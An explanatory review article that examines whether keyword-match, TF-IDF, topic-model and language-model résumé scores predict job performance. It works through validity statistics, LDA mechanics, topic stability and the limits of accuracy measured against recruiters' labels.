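# Whether keyword matches and topic-model scores of résumés predict job performance

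## What does it mean for a résumé score to be valid?

Résumé scoring software gives each job applicant a number for how well their résumé fits a posting. Recruiters use the number to decide which applications to open first, and sometimes which to reject unread. The scoring usually happens inside an applicant tracking system, which stores applications, parses résumés into fields such as past employers, degrees and skills, and lets recruiters search, filter or rank them. Employers rely on these systems mainly because they receive so many applications. A company can receive as many as 2,000 in one day, according to *Understanding Applicant Tracking Systems (ATS) Software Before Submitting a Resume*, a careers page from California State University, Long Beach.

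A keyword match score counts how many of the posting's required terms appear in the résumé, sometimes giving the important ones more weight. A topic-model score compares the themes of the posting and the résumé, using a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of themes and each theme as a probability distribution over words. According to CSULB, many employers now have systems that rank applicants on context as well as keywords. Some of these use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can treat "looked after key accounts" and "client management" as close in meaning although they share no words.

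Employers use résumé scores to help them hire people who will do the job well. A score is valid for that purpose if applicants with higher scores tend to perform better once hired. Much of the research on résumé scoring measures something other than job performance.

### From the résumé to the job

Someone applies for a job in customer support. Software extracts the text of the résumé, sorts it into fields, compares it with the posting and produces a score that determines the applicant's rank in a list. A recruiter may then open the résumé, which may lead to an interview and an offer. If the applicant is hired, a year later a manager rates their work or the company counts how many customer requests they have resolved.

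A researcher could test whether a résumé score matches a label, such as a recruiter's judgement that the résumé is a good fit, whether it predicts whom the employer hires, or whether it predicts how well the people hired perform. A score can match every label and predict every hiring decision and still be useless for predicting performance. Suppose eight people apply for a job, the posting has 20 required terms, and the score is the percentage of those terms that appear in the résumé. The company hires four applicants, the other four find the same kind of work elsewhere, and somebody counts the requests each person resolves.

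| Applicant | Score | Recruiter's label | Hired | Requests resolved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | fit | yes | 14 |
| B | 85 | fit | yes | 18 |
| C | 80 | fit | yes | 18 |
| D | 75 | fit | yes | 14 |
| E | 50 | no fit | no | 14 |
| F | 45 | no fit | no | 18 |
| G | 40 | no fit | no | 18 |
| H | 35 | no fit | no | 14 |

With a cut-off at 60, the score agrees with all eight labels and all eight hiring decisions, but it has no relation to performance. The four people the company hired resolve 16 requests a day on average, and so do the four it rejected.

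Ordinary hiring can produce this result. The recruiter looks for the same terms as the software, so the two agree. The recruiter also works through the list in score order, so the highest scorers get the interviews. Neither fact shows whether someone whose résumé contains 18 of the 20 terms is patient with an angry customer. A real employer would never see the last four numbers in the right-hand column, because it doesn't measure the work of people it rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

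*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) is an example of evidence about labels. It compares a language model's judgements of résumés, on points such as seniority and job title, with values that recruiters had recorded in a working hiring system. The two matched on 924 of 927 values. Because recruiters had given feedback only on selected candidates and features, the paper rightly reports this figure as agreement with recruiters' decisions, not as accuracy against an independent reference. Even complete agreement would not show which candidates were hired or how well they performed.

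Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, distrust agreement with humans as a standard of validity. Earlier tests compared language models' output with human ratings or with an employer's past hires, but those ratings and hiring decisions may have been wrong or biased. So the researchers built résumés whose ranking by qualifications they knew in advance. They collected 186 job descriptions and generated base résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed some required qualifications to make a weaker version and added some preferred ones to make a stronger version. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, chose the better-qualified résumé in 96% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

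They call this percentage "criterion validity", which is unfortunate, because personnel psychologists use the term for a measured relation between a score and a later outcome among real workers. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) likewise uses "validity" for how often a scorer gives the higher score to the résumé that the researchers built to be stronger. Such tests are good for detecting a broken screener, but they assume that the listed qualifications make someone better at the job, and an employer needs to know whether that is true. Castleman and colleagues themselves say that high performance on their measures is necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity.

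### How researchers measure the link

The criterion is the outcome an employer wants a score to predict. In the support job, it could be requests resolved per day, so applicant A's criterion value is 14 and applicant B's is 18. Predictive validity is how strongly a score obtained before hiring is related to a criterion measured afterwards.

Psychologists usually express that strength as a validity coefficient, which is the correlation r between score and criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the score does not improve a straight-line prediction of the criterion. Suppose r is 0.20, and support agents resolve an average of 16 requests a day with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4. An applicant whose score is one standard deviation above the mean should then resolve about 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 more requests a day than the average agent, though individuals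 will vary widely around that prediction. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 applicants from the top half of the scores will be above-average performers, compared with 50 of every 100 chosen at random.

A correlation that low is normal in hiring. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) gives about 0.20 as the usual correlation for mental ability tests, and reports that machine-learning scores of assessments, interviews and work histories do about as well. After statistical correction, the figure for ability tests rises to 0.40. One reason for correcting is range restriction, which means that scores vary less among the people an employer hires than among all applicants. This usually lowers the observed correlation. Readers therefore need to know whether a coefficient is raw or corrected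 before they can interpret it.

The same review reports that computer scores of written applications correlated with human ratings at roughly 0.60, about as highly as human raters correlated with each other. This figure measures agreement with raters, whereas the 0.20 for ability tests measures correlation with job performance, so the two figures don't show that application scoring works three times as well as ability testing. Agreement with raters also can't be converted into validity. If a score correlates 0.60 with a recruiter's ratings, and those ratings correlate 0.20 with performance, the score's own correlation with performance could in principle be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.90. If the score is related to performance only through what the recruiter notices, the correlation is 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.12.

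Campion is more favourable to these tools than many writers on the subject, and judges the evidence strong enough to support machine learning in hiring. But the review's open questions include how valid the technology is for matching candidates to jobs, as measured by candidates' skills, hiring decisions or job performance.

When the outcome is a yes or a no, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If we count anyone among the same eight applicants who resolves more than 16 requests a day as a success, four succeed and four fail, which makes 16 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher score in 8 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. If success instead means being hired, the hired person has the higher score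 in all 16 pairs and the AUC is 1.0, so an AUC means little unless the outcome is reported with it.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. Suppose an employer hires 20 of 100 high scorers and 10 of 100 low scorers. The odds of being hired are 20 to 80 (0.25) for high scorers and 10 to 90 (0.11) for low scorers, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no relation between score and hiring. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities, which overstates the effect, since high scorers here are only twice as likely to be hired. The difference between the two ratios is larger when the outcome is common. If the employer hired 80 of the high scorers and 40 of the low scorers, high scorers would still be twice as likely to be hired, but the odds ratio would be 6.

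Employers rarely decide on a résumé score alone, so they also need to know its incremental validity, which is how much it improves prediction beyond the other information they have. Suppose interview ratings correlate 0.30 with performance and the résumé score correlates 0.20. If the ratings and the score are uncorrelated, the best weighted combination of the two correlates 0.36 with performance. If they correlate 0.50 with each other, because interviewers reward the same experience that the software counts, the best combination correlates only about 0.31 with performance, barely more than the interview ratings alone.

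All of this assumes that a résumé gets the same score every time, which is not true of some newer products. In *HackerRank open sourced its ATS*, Kinsky (2026) describes running one résumé 100 times through a free scoring tool from HackerRank, a company that sells coding tests to employers. The tool converts the file to text, calls a language model six times to extract work history, skills and other fields, adds material from the applicant's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and has the model score everything. The scores ranged from 66 to 99. With a pass mark of 85, the résumé would have failed 65% of the time.

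That was one person's résumé and a small language model, which alone would be weak evidence about commercial software. *Humanless Resources?*, a report from the campaigning organisation Privacy International, describes the same fault in two commercial products. In January and February 2026, the organisation's investigators sent identical CVs to identical job listings on Manatal, an applicant tracking system, and Talenteria, a recruitment platform that uses ChatGPT in candidate screening. Scores for the same CV varied on both, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

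Random variation of this kind limits how well a score can predict anything. In the standard theory of testing, the observed correlation equals the noise-free correlation multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, which here is the correlation between scores from one run and the next. With a reliability of 0.49, a score that would have correlated 0.30 with performance correlates 0.21. A plain keyword count doesn't have this problem, because the same text and list of terms always give the same number, but this repeatability doesn't make the number relevant to the job.

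### What counts as performance

An employer can measure performance by output, such as sales or resolved requests, or by supervisors' ratings. It can also look at training results, promotions, and turnover. Factors other than performance affect all of these. Sales depend on the territory as well as the salesperson, and ratings depend partly on the manager who gives them. Promotion requires a vacancy. Turnover includes both people who failed and people who left for a better offer.

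SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching module from the professional society for workplace psychologists in the United States, warns that conclusions drawn from a faulty criterion have little value and can mislead the people who act on them. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), doubts about the criteria commonly used to validate the ASVAB, the aptitude test for US military recruits, were much of the reason for a military project to measure performance on the job itself. The military hoped to link its enlistment standards to those measurements, if feasible.

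A predictor's validity can depend on the criterion it is tested against. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, pooled 81 independent samples to measure how well work experience gained before hiring, a large part of any résumé, predicts outcomes with a new employer. The corrected correlation of experience was 0.11 with performance in training (21 samples, 8,176 workers), 0.06 with performance on the job (44 samples, 11,785 workers) and 0.00 with turnover (32 samples, 11,676 workers). By the bell-curve arithmetic above, 0.06 means that about 52 of every 100 people from the more experienced half would be above-average performers.

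Experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations predicted job performance hardly better, at 0.07. In a small subset of the studies, experience was somewhat more predictive when workers had just started. An employer that checks its scores against performance in the first few months might therefore see a relation that has faded by the second year. Van Iddekinge and colleagues studied the amount, duration and type of experience, not keyword or topic-model scores, which also pick up skills and qualifications. Their result doesn't establish whether those scores work, but it makes it risky to assume that a closer match to the experience in a posting means a better employee.

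## How do keyword matching and topic models score a résumé?

Keyword matching and topic modelling both begin by turning a résumé into word counts. In a made-up example, two people apply for a job as a Spanish-speaking customer support agent. The recruiter has picked four required terms from the posting: "customer", "complaints", "Spanish" and "Zendesk" (a program for handling customer requests).

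Of two applicants, Ana and Ben, only Ana has done the job before. Her résumé reads: "Client helpdesk, four years. Answered client questions and settled client grievances in Zendesk. Trained new staff on Zendesk. Fluent Spanish." Ben's reads: "Warehouse manager, six years. Ran warehouse rotas and warehouse stock counts. Passed customer complaints on to the Zendesk team."

### Keyword matching

A Boolean filter joins terms with AND, OR and NOT, and returns only the résumés that satisfy the whole expression. The search "customer AND complaints AND Zendesk" leaves out Ana's résumé because she wrote "client" and "grievances". It returns Ben's because of one sentence about handing complaints to somebody else.

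A recruiter who thinks of the synonyms can search for "(customer OR client) AND (complaints OR grievances) AND Zendesk", which returns both applicants. Adding "AND Spanish" to the original search returns nobody. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze call this problem "feast or famine" in *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, because Boolean searches often return either almost nothing or thousands of documents. The filter also doesn't rank the résumés it returns.

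A keyword match score does give an order:

score = total weight of the required terms found ÷ total weight of all required terms

If all four terms have equal weight, Ana scores 2/4 (50%) and Ben scores 3/4 (75%). If the recruiter gives Spanish a weight of 3 and leaves the others at 1, Ana scores 4/6 (67%) and Ben scores 3/6 (50%). So the ranking depends on the weights. A recruiter can base the weights on a job analysis, a systematic study of the job's tasks and the skills they require, but the software also works with guessed weights.

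Missing text also affects the score in the same way as a missing skill. *Toward a traceable, explainable, and fair JD/Resume recommendation system* (Barrak, 2021) describes one collection in which 90% of résumés had no summary field and 23% had no résumé body.

TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", sets the weights automatically. It multiplies the number of times a term occurs in a document by a measure of how rare the term is in the whole collection:

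TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in document d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number that contain t. *Tf-idf weighting* (2008), a page from the online edition of the same textbook, explains that the weight is highest when a term occurs many times in only a few documents. Suppose the company has 1,000 résumés on file and uses base-10 logarithms. The table below includes only seven words to keep the sums short.

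| Term | Résumés containing it | Rarity weight, log(N / df) | Count in posting | Count in Ana's résumé | Count in Ben's résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| customer | 500 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| complaints | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zendesk | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Spanish | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| client | 100 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| grievances | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| warehouse | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

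Multiplying each count by its rarity weight gives one list of numbers, or vector, for the posting and one for each résumé. The software then treats the posting as a very short document and computes the cosine similarity between its vector q and the résumé's vector d:

cosine(q, d) = Σ qₜdₜ ÷ (√Σ qₜ² × √Σ dₜ²)

The numerator multiplies the two weights for each term and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. When the weights can't be negative, the score ranges from 0 (no shared terms) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). *Queries as vectors*, another page of the textbook, notes that a document can have a high cosine score without containing every term in the search.

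Ana's numerator is 2 × 4 for Zendesk plus 1 × 1 for Spanish, or 9. The vector lengths are 2.47 for the posting and 5.20 for her résumé, so her score is 9 ÷ (2.47 × 5.20) = 0.70. Ben's score is 5.09 ÷ (2.47 × 3.75) = 0.55.

Ana now ranks first, but only because she mentioned Zendesk twice. With one mention she would score 0.52 and fall behind Ben. If she had written "customer" and "complaints" instead of "client" and "grievances", she would score 0.96 for the same experience. Many programs trim words to a common stem, so "complaint" matches "complaints", but trimming can't match "client" to "customer".

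The rarer a term is among the résumés on file, the more weight it gets. "Zendesk" counts for nearly seven times as much as "customer" here because few résumés mention it. Nobody has checked whether experience with Zendesk makes someone a better support agent.

Dividing by length stops applicants from raising their score by pasting the same text in twice, but it also lowers the score of anyone with a varied career. If Ana added a line about an earlier job, using the word "warehouse" three times, her score would drop from 0.70 to 0.61, even though she would be no worse at customer support.

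Except for exact-phrase search, these methods all ignore word order, so computer scientists call them "bag-of-words" methods. They give "Ana trained the manager" and "the manager trained Ana" the same score.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

A topic model can connect "client" with "customer" without a list of synonyms, because both words tend to appear alongside the same other words in résumés. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the most widely used topic model, LDA, for collections of text in general.

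LDA is based on an imaginary account of how a document is written. The writer first picks a length, then randomly picks a mixture of topics, say 80% helpdesk work and 20% warehouse work. For each word, the writer picks a topic according to that mixture, then a word according to that topic's probabilities. This account gives every possible résumé a probability, so a computer can look for the topics and mixtures that make the real résumés likely.

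Suppose a model has just two topics, which give our seven words these probabilities. Other words make up the rest of each topic.

| Word | Helpdesk topic | Warehouse topic |
|---|---|---|
| customer | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| client | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| complaints | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| grievances | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Zendesk | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Spanish | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| warehouse | 0.001 | 0.10 |

If θₖ is the share of topic k in a résumé, the probability that any given word in it is w is:

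p(w) = Σ θₖ × p(w | topic k)

In a résumé that is 80% helpdesk and 20% warehouse, the probability that the next word is "client" is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.066.

The program uses only the words in the résumés to estimate the word probabilities of every topic, the topic mixture of every résumé, and the topic behind each word. An exact calculation is infeasible, so programs approximate it. Gibbs sampling repeatedly reassigns words to topics at random, favouring assignments that fit the rest of the data, and discards the early rounds. Variational methods adjust a simpler distribution until it is as close as possible to the exact one. They are usually faster but may understate the uncertainty in the estimates, according to *Model Selection for Latent Dirichlet Allocation In Assessment Data* (Mardones-Segovia, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), a study of LDA for exam answers.

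A topic model produces numbered word lists. A person has to read each list and decide, for example, that topic 1 is "helpdesk", and the list may not correspond to a real skill. Blei and colleagues make "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their use in representing word probabilities.

### The settings

Someone has to set three numbers before fitting the model: alpha (α), beta (β) and the number of topics. Alpha controls how many topics the model expects in one résumé. At α = 1, every possible mixture is equally likely before the model has seen any words. Below 1, the model expects a few topics to dominate, and above 1 it expects a more even spread. Beta does the same for the words within a topic, so a small β gives narrow topics and a large β gives broad ones. (Blei and colleagues use β for the word probabilities themselves and call this setting η.)

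Alpha works roughly like a number of imaginary words that the model adds to each topic before it reads the résumé. If n words come from a résumé and nₖ of them belong to topic k, then in a model with K topics the estimated share of topic k is about:

(nₖ + α) ÷ (n + Kα)

If a model has 42 topics and assigns all 100 usable words in a résumé to one of them, that topic's share depends on α. With α = 1, the share is 101 ÷ 142, or 71%. With α = 1/42, a common default, it is 99%, a difference of about 28 percentage points for the same text. The effect is smaller for longer résumés. Software can also estimate α from the collection so that nobody has to choose it, but then an applicant's mixture depends on the other people in the collection.

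A topic model with too few topics may group Java and web design under "programming", so it can't distinguish people who do quite different work. If it has too many, it may split Java across two topics and give two equally experienced Java programmers different mixtures because they listed different tools.

### How a new résumé gets its mixture

When a new résumé arrives, the software keeps the topics fixed and estimates only the résumé's mixture of them. It starts with equal shares for all topics and calculates how likely each topic is to have produced each word. It then adds up those probabilities to get new shares, and repeats both calculations until the shares stop changing.

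For Ana, the first step gives each "client" a probability of 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.01) = 0.89 of coming from the helpdesk topic. Each "Zendesk" gets 0.98, "grievances" gets 0.91 and "Spanish", which is equally common in both topics, gets 0.5. The probabilities for her seven counted words add up to about 6.0, so her helpdesk share is 86%. A second round raises it to 97%, and if we leave out α, it keeps climbing towards 100%. Ana's résumé gets this high share even though it never uses the word "customer".

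Ben's helpdesk share settles at about 47% because three of his six counted words come from the one sentence about complaints. In a full-length résumé with hundreds of words about warehouses, the same sentence would have almost no effect on the share. This is an advantage of the topic model over a keyword filter, which treats one mention the same as fifty.

LDA works less well on short texts because they contain too few words that occur together. Mardones-Segovia and colleagues cite several studies in which this weakened its results. The model also has no data on which topic a new word belongs to, such as the name of a program that came out after the model was fitted.

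### From a mixture to a score

An employer scores a résumé's topic mixture by comparing it with the mixture wanted for the job. Suppose a company wants a Java developer who also knows web development and some web design, and sets the wanted mixture at 0.5 Java, 0.3 web development and 0.2 web design. One applicant's résumé has a mixture of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and another's has (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

A common measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a wanted mixture P with a résumé's mixture Q:

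D(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is 0 when the mixtures are identical and increases as they differ more, so a lower number means a better match. For the first applicant it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.112 − 0.086 + 0 = 0.025. For the second it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.235 + 0.330 + 0.139 = 0.233, so the first applicant ranks higher.

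The applicant with twice as much Java ranks lower, even though Java is the main requirement, because topic shares must add up to 1 and more text about Java leaves a smaller share for other topics. The mixture also doesn't measure skill. Applicants with ten months and ten years of Java experience can have identical mixtures if they divide their résumés among topics in the same way.

The choice of formula can change the ranking too. A third applicant, with almost nothing on web design, has the mixture (0.6, 0.399, 0.001). The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.88, far worse than the second applicant's 0.233, because the formula heavily penalises a wanted topic that is nearly absent. If the share were exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite. Cosine similarity, also commonly used, reverses their order, giving the third applicant 0.95 and the second 0.90. An employer could defend either ranking,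 depending on whether somebody without web design could still do the job, which neither formula measures.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each mixture with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

It also gives the same result whichever mixture comes first, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence does not.

Some systems instead use LDA to pick out keywords. *Resume Evaluation through Latent Dirichlet Allocation and Natural Language Processing* (Jagwani, Meghani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that rates résumés from 0 to 10. It multiplies a score for keyword matches by a score for matches within the text that those keywords pick out. The rating is 5 plus the number of standard deviations by which this product exceeds the average, with limits at 0 and 10. In the paper's example, a product of 0.4 with an average of 0.3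 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a rating of 7. If the average were 0.35, the same résumé would get 6. The abstract reports 82% accuracy from a test of extracting details such as names, degrees and skills from 20 résumés, which did not measure whether the ratings were right.

LDA can also work on data other than words. *In-Session Personalization for Talent Search* (2018) describes a system that applies it to the recorded properties of candidates for a position. Each topic is then a set of properties that tend to occur together, and a candidate can belong to several topics.

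### A topic search on real CVs

Schiller (2019), in *Knowledge Discovery from CVs*, describes in unusual detail how to build a topic search, using the same wanted mixture of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Schiller ran a program that searched the web for terms such as "Java" together with "CV" and saved about 27,000 PDF files. Many weren't CVs, so Schiller trained a classifier to sort them, which labeled about 95% of 1,291 test documents correctly. Schiller then kept only the presumed CVs in German, which left 2,410 from IT specialists.

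Schiller then tried 160 ways of preparing the text and chose between them by semantic coherence, a measure of how often a topic's leading words occur close together. The usual formula is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −ln p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the chance that a short stretch of text contains word a, and p(a, b) is the chance that it contains both a and b. If "Java" appears in 10% of stretches, "Eclipse" (a tool for writing Java) in 5%, and both together in 4%, their NPMI is 0.65. NPMI is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance would predict and 1 for words that always appear together.

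The most coherent version, with an average coherence of 0.161, kept nouns but dropped verbs, adjectives, adverbs and every word found in fewer than 40 documents. Schiller had already removed numbers from all versions. This filtering makes the topics tidier, but it removes much of what a recruiter would read a CV for. "Led a Java project" and "assisted on a Java project" become the same two nouns. "Cut response times by 40%" loses its verb and its figure. A skill that only 1% of the applicants have disappears, however valuable it is.

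Schiller next fitted models with every even number of topics from 2 to 100 and chose 42 based on coherence. Two people read each topic's word list and agreed on its meaning, apart from small differences in wording. They found 23 topics about IT skills, four about business and management, and 15 about school or university careers. The leading words of one IT topic were "java", "eclipse", the German word for "development", "xml", "spring", "j2ee" and "oracle". Schiller labelled 21 of the 27 IT and business topics for use in searches and left out the six whose meaning was less clear.

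The 15 education topics affect a CV's score even though nobody searches for them. Suppose two CVs cover Java, web development and web design in exactly the wanted proportions, but half of one CV is about university. That CV's shares of the three topics are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so its divergence from the wanted mixture is 0.69 rather than 0, three times that of the applicant with 80% Java. Unless the software removes the education topics and rescales the rest, recent graduates will tend to rank lower because they describe their studies.

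The top result of the Java topic search was a senior Java developer who also reported a lot of web development and some design work. Schiller judged the rest of the top ten similarly good. A keyword search for "java AND 'web development' AND 'web design'" found only four CVs, none of which fitted well. One belonged to a manager who had once run a Java project, a false match like Ben. In eight more topic searches, the top CVs listed the skills Schiller had asked for.

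The keyword search was a weak baseline, though, because it required two exact phrases in a collection of mostly German text, with no synonyms or ranking. A TF-IDF search, or a Boolean search by a recruiter who knew that web developers write "JavaScript" and "HTML", would have been a fairer test. Schiller judged relevance by reading the top results, and suggests that later work involve a human resources expert and real job offers. The study shows that a topic search can find CVs that describe the wanted skills, in one field and one language, but it had no data on hiring or job performance.

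### How stable are the topics?

If topics are going to affect someone's chance of a job, it matters whether they reflect applicants' skills or accidents of how the model was fitted. Coherence can't show which they reflect, because it measures only whether a topic's words belong together. The words of Schiller's academic topic, which include "university", "research" and "science", plainly belong together, but they could still have nothing to do with being a good programmer.

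Coherence can also lead to the wrong number of topics. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated 50 artificial collections of documents from ten known topics, then fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. When the topics shared no words, coherence correctly peaked at ten. When they overlapped, it generally peaked at fewer. CVs from a single profession overlap a great deal. For example, two of Schiller's IT topics, one on Java and one on web development, both have "development" among their leading words. Choosing the number of topics by coherence could therefore merge skills an employer wants to tell apart. On real messages from 20 labelled newsgroups, however, coherence kept rising beyond 20 topics, so it can also lead to too many.

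Researchers can also choose the number of topics using the average similarity between topics or perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts documents it hasn't seen. Mardones-Segovia and colleagues found that these two measures gave the most accurate choices in simulations designed to resemble exam data.

LDA can produce different topics each time it runs, even with the same settings and résumés, because it starts from random numbers. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Reliability of Topic Modeling*, give an example with two topics. In nine of ten runs, the model assigned documents 99.8% to one topic and 0.2% to the other. In the remaining run, it split the same documents nearly evenly between the two. With shifts that large, the same résumé could look like a specialist's in one run and a generalist's in another.

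They also fitted larger models 100 times each and measured reliability with omega, a coefficient that is 1 when the runs agree perfectly. On artificial text, omega was 0.69 with 20 topics, 0.69 with 50 and 0.57 with 100. On 5,223 real complaints about cryptocurrency companies, it was 0.92, 0.82 and 0.75. Reliability was lowest with 100 topics in both cases. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern, with the random start mattering most at five topics and least at 200, among the sizes it tested. The two studies used different texts and different measures of stability, so neither supports a general rule about how many topics give a reliable model. An employer would have to refit its own model to check its stability.

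Instability affects a topic model's explanations more than its predictions. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used the topics to predict whether a company had responded to a complaint on time. With 100 topics, accuracy varied between 80% and 87% from run to run. But the weight of the word "transfer" in the prediction ranged from −81.7 to +49.8, so the word counted heavily in favour of a timely response in some runs and against it in others. A company that used such a model on résumés might predict about equally well after each refit but give applicants contradictory reasons for their scores.

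An employer that fits one model and keeps it won't notice any of this, because it scores every applicant with the same topics. But the ranking still depends partly on a random number used in fitting the model. If the employer later refits the model to include new résumés, the topics may change, and any evidence that the old scores were valid may no longer apply.

Good agreement between runs doesn't prove that a topic model is accurate, though, because the model can make the same mistake every time. In simulations by Magsarjav and colleagues, repeated runs usually resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics.

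Newer topic models, such as BERTopic, group documents with clustering algorithms, and their results can also vary between runs. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that agreement between runs of standard implementations is often only about 0.72, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Embeddings and language models

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that represents the meaning of a word or a longer text. A program computes the numbers from huge amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. In an embedding with only two numbers, "customer" might be (0.6, 0.8), "client" (0.8, 0.6) and "warehouse" (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity is then 0.96 between "customer" and "client" and 0.28 between "customer" and "warehouse". A TF-IDF score would treat all three words as unrelated.

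Software can score a résumé by turning the whole text into one embedding, doing the same for the posting, and computing the cosine between the two. This resembles the TF-IDF calculation, but the numbers don't stand for particular words or for topics that a person can label. Ana's synonyms would lower her score only a little. But words can appear in similar surroundings without being interchangeable. "Spanish" and "Portuguese" are likely to have similar embeddings, yet an agent who speaks only Portuguese can't help a caller who speaks only Spanish.

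Older embeddings give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs. Language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, adjust those numbers to the surrounding words, so "complaints" can have different numbers in "settled complaints" and in "passed complaints on". The model therefore keeps information that distinguishes Ana's work from Ben's and that a bag-of-words method discards, but whether the final score uses it depends on the training.

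A developer can also train a language model on labelled pairs of résumés and postings. Barrak, a research proposal from Polytechnique Montréal, takes this approach with CamemBERT, a French-language relative of BERT, using pairs labelled as matching or not matching. It would combine the model with ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations, partly to make the matches easier to explain. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. The score then estimates how likely a pair is to be labelled a match, so it depends on what the people who supplied the labels were looking for.

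An employer can use a chatbot-style model without any training data of its own. The software sends the model the posting, the résumé and some instructions, and the model generates a score one piece of text at a time. Because it usually picks each piece partly at random, the same résumé can get different scores, as happened with the HackerRank tool. The scores are also hard to check, because the model computes them from billions of internal numbers. Anyone can recompute Ana's 0.70 from the table of seven words and see that a second mention of Zendesk decided her rank. To find out why a language model ranked Ana below Ben, an employer has to change her résumé a word or a line at a time and score it again.

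## What does accuracy on labelled résumés measure?

Developers usually test a résumé score by comparing it with labels, the answers they have decided to treat as correct. Matching accuracy is how often the two agree. High accuracy shows that the software can reproduce whatever judgement produced the labels, on résumés like those tested.

Accuracy also depends on which résumés the software is supposed to reject. Suppose a test for a customer support job contains 100 résumés from qualified support agents, 100 from support agents who lack a required skill, and 800 from nurses, welders and people in other unrelated occupations. A program that accepts every support agent and rejects everybody else gets 900 of the 1,000 right, so it is 90% accurate even though it doesn't distinguish qualified support agents from unqualified ones.

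### Recruiters' decisions

Past decisions are the most realistic labels because they record what an employer did. In *ConFit v3*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a hiring company's records of 27,421 acceptances and 30,690 rejections. Three of the researchers work for the staffing company Intellipro. For each job in the test, an older matching model picked 20 promising résumés, and the new model had to rank the accepted ones first.

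The researchers treated a résumé as a negative if it had no recorded decision for the job, so many of the negatives in these lists were not rejections. Fewer than 0.05% of the possible pairs of résumé and job had a recorded decision. Some of the people labelled as negatives would have been strong candidates who never applied.

The researchers measured success with nDCG@10, a common score for rankings. If a list has one accepted résumé, nDCG@10 is 1 when that résumé comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.50 when it comes third and 0 when it falls below tenth place. A random order of 20 résumés would average 0.23. The best version of ConFit v3 scored 0.61. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which weren't trained on these labels, scored 0.57 and 0.58.

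The researchers read the training examples that the model found hardest, and many contained résumés that looked stronger than the accepted one. They removed every example in which an untrained model had ranked the accepted résumé first in fewer than 40% of its attempts. This left about a third of the data, and nDCG@10 rose from 0.55 to 0.58 in an early version of the system.

They reasonably conclude that the labels are noisy. But a recruiter may have accepted someone for a good reason that the model couldn't detect, and the filter would remove that example too. We can't determine which explanation is right from acceptances and rejections, because they don't show how the accepted applicants did in the job.

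Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Alibaba, tested twelve language models on a different record of employers' opinions in *EHR-Bench*. Their test included 900 pairs of a person and a job from a matching competition that used data from the Chinese job site Zhaopin. In 478 pairs, HR staff had marked the applicant as satisfactory. The other 422 counted as negatives. In 215 of these, the person applied but HR staff did not mark them as satisfactory. In the remaining 207, nearly half of the negatives, the person looked at the job but never applied, so no employer had rejected them.

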